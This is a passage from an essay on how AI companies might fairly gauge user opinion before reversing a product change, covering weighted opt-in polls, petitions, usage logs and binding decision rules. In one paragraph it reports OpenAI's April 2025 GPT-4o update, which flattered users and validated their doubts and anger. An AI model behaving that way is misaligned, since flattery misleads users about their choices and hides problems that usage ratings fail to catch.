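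The method assumes that, within each group, people who answer have the same views as people who don't. That was plausible for the Xbox poll because party and previous vote predict how someone will vote very well. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) says the method works only with strong predictors like these. Opinions about a new AI product may not follow party or age at all, but a company's logs could supply better predictors, such as how often someone used the feature. Even with good predictors, the method is less transparent than random sampling. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which discusses the Xbox poll as its authors' own work, concedes that opt-in samples lack the theoretical foundation of random ones and that their margins of error have no clear meaning.

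Surveys taken in the middle of a row can also mislead, because the row may affect who answers. In the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that most of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered, and little came from people changing their minds. If memory users answer more readily in the week of the withdrawal than a month later, a company could wrongly conclude that their anger has faded.

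Post-stratification can't turn a petition's signatures into an estimate of public opinion. Xbox users could name either candidate, so their answers gave information about how each group was divided. But everyone who signs a petition supports it, so y_j is 100% in every group, and the weighted average is 100% whatever the weights. Counting everyone who didn't sign as satisfied would be no better, since that would put opposition to the withdrawal at 3.6%.

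### Do AI companies already do this?

Some AI companies have started to link what users say with what those users do. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode and its heaviest users in November 2024, and linked 4,076 responses to their accounts. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported only slightly more distress. OpenAI therefore had some evidence, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, that such changes could bother more than just the heaviest users. However, the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, even though voice mode had started on phones.

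Anthropic (2026) invited a random sample of users to take a survey and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. It left out people with fewer than five recent sessions. That suits a study of AI at work, but in a survey about a withdrawn feature it would exclude many people who had given up on the product. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studies AI summaries in search engines, pairing records of 6,589 searches with ratings from the people who made them. Neither project combined complaints, logs and a random survey to decide whether to reverse a particular change.

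Several measures can also agree and still be wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that trial users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the trial, then withdrew the update within days of releasing it. Ratings and usage data both depend on what people enjoy at the time, so both missed the problem. A survey a month later about whether the chatbot's advice had been good might have revealed it.

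### What stops a company from choosing the number it likes?

Collecting more evidence gives a company more figures to choose from. The company in the example could truthfully announce that 0.4% of those able to cancel had done so, that 3.6% of memory users had signed the petition, that 15% of all subscribers wanted the feature back, or that 60% of memory users did. An executive who wants to save money will be tempted to cite the first figure.

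OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 after feedback from what it called "a subset of Plus and Pro users", and retired it in 2026, citing the 0.1% figure. Both reasons may have been sincere, but nobody outside the company can tell how many users it would have taken to bring the model back in 2025 or to save it in 2026.

A developer can commit to a decision rule before seeing the results. Facebook tried this by promising that votes on its policies would be binding if 30% of users took part. In 2009 only 0.32% did, and about three-quarters of them preferred the company's new documents. Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and accept the result (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, 2009). In December 2012, 668,872 people voted and 88% wanted to keep the existing policies. This time Facebook applied the threshold and adopted its new policies despite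 the vote (Schrage, *Our Site Governance Vote*, 2012).

The rule was also nearly impossible to satisfy. During an earlier vote in June 2012, the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that a binding result required 300 million votes, and that only 290,000 people had voted with a day to go. It accused Facebook of designing the vote to fall short. Even with a higher turnout, the voters might not have been typical of Facebook's users. Facebook could easily have surveyed a random sample of 1,000 users, which would have been a better guide to what users wanted.

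A better rule for the memory feature would specify the sample, the questions and the date, and commit the company to restoring the feature if, say, at least half of its users want it back and fewer than a fifth want it gone. The company should be able to depart from the rule if the survey reveals an unexpected problem, such as the feature exposing secrets to an abusive partner, but it should explain why in public. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when trials look good. The promise is sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how strong the signals have to be, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise.

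A company can also publish its data, including the denominators. If OpenAI had said whether the 0.1% was a share of daily or weekly users, and how many of them could choose GPT-4o, readers wouldn't have had to guess. It could have done so without revealing anything about individual users.

Hiring an outside firm isn't enough if the company controls what happens to the results. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Carrier Management (2025) reported court filings in which American school districts alleged that Meta ended the research after participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to TechSpot, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company had dropped the study because its method was flawed. Without a published study, outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

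Anthropic tried a more independent arrangement in 2026. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, and the researchers were free to publish inconvenient findings (Anthropic, 2026). They still depended on Anthropic, which chose them and paid to run the analyses. They also saw only categories produced by Claude, not the conversations themselves, which made mistakes hard to catch.

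A survey about a withdrawn feature would be simpler to hand over to outsiders, because they could ask people directly. They would need a contract that let them publish whatever they found. They would also need the company to send their invitations to a random sample of the feature's users, since only the company has the list.
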